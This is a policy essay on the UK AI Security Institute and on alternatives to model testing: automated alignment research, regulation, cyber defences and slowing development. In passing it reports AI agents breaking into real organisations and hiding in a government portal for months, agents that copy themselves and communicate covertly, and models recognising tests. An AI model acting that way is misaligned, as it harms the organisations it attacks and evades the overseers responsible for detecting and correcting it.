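AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At one doubling every five months, the length would grow about 28-fold during a two-year research grant. The Alignment Project took almost seven months just to choose its first projects. In May 2026 the Malaysian newspaper The Star quoted Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as saying that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her up at night.

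Understanding a failure can be slow even for a company with full access to its own models. After its models broke into real organisations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. It found, however, that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its later models. It suspects, with some evidence, that changes to its training caused the decline.

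The speed objection applies most clearly to research on particular models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, studied models that companies had replaced by the time the results appeared. Theoretical work can stay relevant for longer. Researchers are still developing debate, which dates from 2018, and a proof about a program holds however capable the attacker's model becomes. But theory is also the least likely to produce something usable within a few years. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

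### Could AI do the safety research?

If AI is driving such fast progress, it might speed up safety research too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) notes that leading models already help develop their successors and asks whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). AI agents running on Claude proposed training methods and data to correct each failure, tried them on a model and used the results to improve the next attempt. The agents had to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without losing much of its general capability.

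The automated researchers reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The study measures success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

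According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had been honest in 60% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap would raise that to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%.

That comparison does not show that Claude is the better researcher, because the human figure comes from the ideas of 28 people, while the agents reached theirs through what Anthropic calls "iterative testing". People who could test and revise their ideas as often might have closed much more of the gap. The agents also did no better when they started from human ideas. This result is more informative, because it suggests that they did not need guidance from experienced researchers on these problems.

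The title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers can already measure with public benchmarks. An agent needs a score to tell whether its last attempt helped. Nobody has a score they can trust for a model that hides its goals or recognises tests. The evidence that the ten fixes worked also comes entirely from evaluations. If training taught a model to recognise Petri's scenarios and behave well in them, the results would look the same. Automated research of this kind therefore makes good evaluations more important.

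AI will speed up other research as well. Suppose a safety method needs six years of work and the dangerous system it is meant for needs four. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the system arrives after one year and the method after eighteen months. The method is still late, though by six months instead of two years. For the method to arrive first, AI would have to speed up safety research more than one and a half times as much as capabilities research. That may be difficult, because capabilities such as programming are often easier to score than safety.

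### Does safety research make AI safer?

Critics of the field also object that some of what researchers call safety is just capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the scores of dozens of models on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

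A correlation of 0.9, for instance, would mean that differences in capability statistically account for 81% of the variation in safety scores. The safety benchmark could still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers and so make its users safer. But companies will make models more knowledgeable anyway, so public money for such work would add little. *Safetywashing* proposes that safety research pursue goals that researchers can separate, by experiment, from general advances in capability. That would help AISI apply its rule of funding only work that others neglect.

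The paper's correlations describe the models and benchmarks of 2024, and both have changed a great deal since, but its proposal is still useful for judging newer work. Chen and colleagues partly meet it, because they checked that general capability stayed roughly level while the safety scores rose, so greater capability can't explain the gains. But the agent that found these safety fixes is also an advance in capability, because an agent that can design and run training experiments to make a model more honest can probably do the same to make a model better at programming.

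Much useful safety research also has commercial uses. Better supervision lets companies train more capable systems, as the Singapore Consensus warns, and better interpretability might help them find out why a model performs badly. A funder that refused all such work would have little left to support beyond theory and containment. Funders can reasonably ask applicants how their work would improve safety in ways that the next, larger model would not by itself.

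### Would legal powers achieve more than knowledge?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, accepted early that evaluations were insufficient but drew a different conclusion. Its *Safety first?* (2024) draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, and with experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. It argues that safety is not a property of a model by itself. A medicines regulator knows fairly well how doctors will use a new drug, but developers can build a language model into almost any product, and a small change to the product may override the model's safety features. AISI could test one version of a model while the public used another.

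The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test products where people use them. It suggested starting with AI tools the government was trying out, such as Red Box, and studying how they affected the staff who used them. Such studies would produce evidence about real products and their users, which tests of a general-purpose model cannot supply. They would not help much with a model that tries to escape during training, before any product exists.

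The second part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal was legislation that would let AISI and other regulators demand access to models, training data and documents, block releases, and remove unsafe products from the market. The institute compared the voluntary system to one in which manufacturers set the standards for testing their new drugs and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It estimated that an effective regulator of this kind typically costs more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry fees or levies might have to fund it.

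The Ada Lovelace Institute says testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". This goes too far, because companies added biological safeguards in 2025 without a regulator forcing them to. The more serious difficulty is that an approval system needs a standard. A medicines regulator can refuse a drug because a clinical trial measures its benefits and harms. No comparable trial exists for leading AI models, so a regulator with the power to block them would have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them.

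Other powers depend much less on science. A law could require companies to report incidents, keep records of training runs, let inspectors in and follow their published safety policies. An official doesn't need to understand how a model caused a break-in to check whether the company reported it within a day. Parliament could therefore pass such a law now and wait for better evidence before creating a system of approval.

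The Ada Lovelace Institute has kept pressing for legislation. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes Andrew Strait, then the institute's associate director: "Governing AI is about more than just evaluating AI." In August 2025 the institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). One test concerned who decides what "safe AI" means. Research can inform that decision, but how much risk the public should bear is a political question.

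### Is AISI still the right kind of body?

By the autumn of 2026 this had become an argument about AISI itself. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In August 2026 Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the promise had been based on capabilities AI might one day have, and that AI now had them. He pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

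Members of Parliament also began pressing the government after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also questioned the independence of ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI, because its chair had accepted a senior role at Anthropic. Three days later, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July had been confirmed only that week.

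In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor wrote that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but is in a delicate position. The government defended AISI in a statement quoted by LBC, saying that Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and that AISI works closely with companies to make their models safer.

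Whether research is the right complement to testing depends on what AISI is for. The government did not set it up as a regulator, so it has not failed by leaving companies unregulated. The more useful question is whether AISI should also regulate them. In its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), the campaign group ControlAI recommended that Congress give the American institute a similar role, as an independent agency with the authority to set and enforce safety standards.

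Combining the two jobs would put the inspectors beside the people who understand the models. But companies might share less with researchers who could use the information to block a release, and regulatory duties could crowd out research that has no deadline. Britain could avoid both problems by giving regulatory powers to a separate body that relies on AISI for technical advice. AISI could then use that body's powers to obtain models that it now has to request.

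### How much can stronger defences do?

The government's preferred answer is for countries to harden and build their defences. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said this at the Labour Party's conference in September, where he called testing "good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reporting from an interview in Fortune). He was mainly concerned about present risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions.

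Defences have the advantage of working against any model. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its software is safer from models that AISI never tested, stolen models, and ordinary criminals.

Narayan announced several measures on 12 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, three ministers will lead an effort to use advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department will work out how to respond to and contain agents that cause incidents. The government will also amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, reviews of serious incidents, and AI risks to essential services.

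The first measure builds on methods that the government had already tried. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials found and fixed more than 400 software flaws at events using advanced models, and that a monitoring service helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that two pilots together found over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. The method finds flaws, but these numbers don't measure how many remain or how many an attacker would have used. Eight days is also a long time to leave a known weakness unfixed if a model can write a working attack in an afternoon.

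A cyberattack in late November forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, showing how much work was left. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street said the bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. The government promised only to review whether the rules should also cover its own services, such as the department's.

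The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Narayan has also advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disables the first. Advice like this costs the government almost nothing and does not depend on any discovery about AI.

Other defences do depend on research. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold, told Infosecurity Magazine that a duty to report incidents would have little effect unless companies could see what their agents were doing at the time. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent whose presence in Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. Containing a rogue agent also requires knowing how such agents hide, copy themselves and communicate, which researchers are still learning.

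Defences are weakest where the harm is new or moves faster than repairs. A software company can send out a fix within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to produce and distribute. A government also cannot prepare every institution for systems that develop new attack methods by themselves. Narayan told Fortune that it takes significant "logical loops" to get from today's risks to an existential one. But someone who, like Hubinger, sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade has much less reason to be satisfied with hardening.

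### Should development wait for the science?

The UK government wrote in AISI's founding paper that people's ability to develop powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe". If so, speeding up the science is one way to close the gap, and slowing down development is the other.

In AISI's letter, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico, the letter also said that signs of the process may appear only after it has begun. A government that waits for clear evidence might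 then act too late, and a pause agreed in advance would avoid that risk.

Those who want to slow AI development disagree about how far to go. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has called for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control, including any that can improve or copy themselves. Its policy director argues in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) that companies should limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has proposed an international treaty that would regulate the development of superintelligence without banning innovation.

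Some developers support a milder version. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists senior OpenAI staff among those who signed a call for the means to control the pace of development, and quotes Anthropic's endorsement of it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a November essay proposing laws that would include independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace. Critics doubt that the company follows its own advice, and the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) in the same month.

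On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, as AISI's figure suggests, it grows by roughly a fifth in six weeks. Six weeks is long enough to repair a known fault or finish an audit, but not to complete a research programme.

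The US government opposes slowing down. President Trump says it would give China an advantage, and has called people who ask for it a negative force. According to Stan, his administration has also cautioned other G20 countries against heavy-handed international regulation of AI. WSOC-TV's Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* quotes Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

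The argument about China is a strong objection to a pause by one country or company. If American developers stopped and others carried on, less careful organisations might end up with the most capable systems, and the United States would have less influence over them. The argument is much weaker against an agreement that binds every leading developer. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, although he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. On AISI's figures, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would double at least twice more before the summit.

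An agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Governments would have to know where the largest collections of AI chips are and what their owners use them for, without learning every commercial secret. Narayan said in October that Britain might use its experience in semiconductor design to develop such verification methods. Nobody has yet shown that these methods would be reliable enough for rival states to trust.

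*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, makes a different objection. It welcomes outside oversight but argues that pacing alone would not limit the long-term risk, because models are becoming so good at recognising tests that "Future experiments will tell us almost nothing new" about how they would behave without human control. If so, more time for today's kind of testing would achieve little. The prediction seems too strong, since researchers have already suppressed a model's test awareness and seen its behaviour change. But the concern is still a good reason to spend any pause on such methods rather than on more of the same tests.

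### Which alternatives compete with research?

These proposals take different resources from research, and most of them also need something from it.

| Proposal | What it takes from research | What it needs from research |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to report incidents and give access | Some staff time | Little at first |
| Power to approve or block models | Many specialists, and public money unless a levy pays | A standard of evidence for safety |
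| Stronger defences | Public money and security engineers | Little for fixing known flaws, more for containing agents |
| Slower development | Little public money | Ways to verify compliance and to decide when to resume |

AISI received a large increase in the October Budget, so it is probably limited more by staff, who are harder to replace, than by money. Since October the government has asked AISI to help plan the response to rogue agents, publish details of new international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami, support companies with independent evaluations and offer its expertise to other countries. All of this needs people who understand the most advanced models, and AISI had already lost much of its alignment team that year. A minister can see within weeks whether AISI has delivered a standard, but may wait years to learn whether a research project was worthwhile, so research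 is the easiest work to postpone.

Slower development is the only one of these proposals that would give researchers more time. Its supporters still have to say when development could resume, and nobody can yet check whether resuming would be safe. Without research, a pause would have to end on an arbitrary date or continue indefinitely. But if nothing limits the pace of development, companies may build new systems before researchers have learned how to make them safe.
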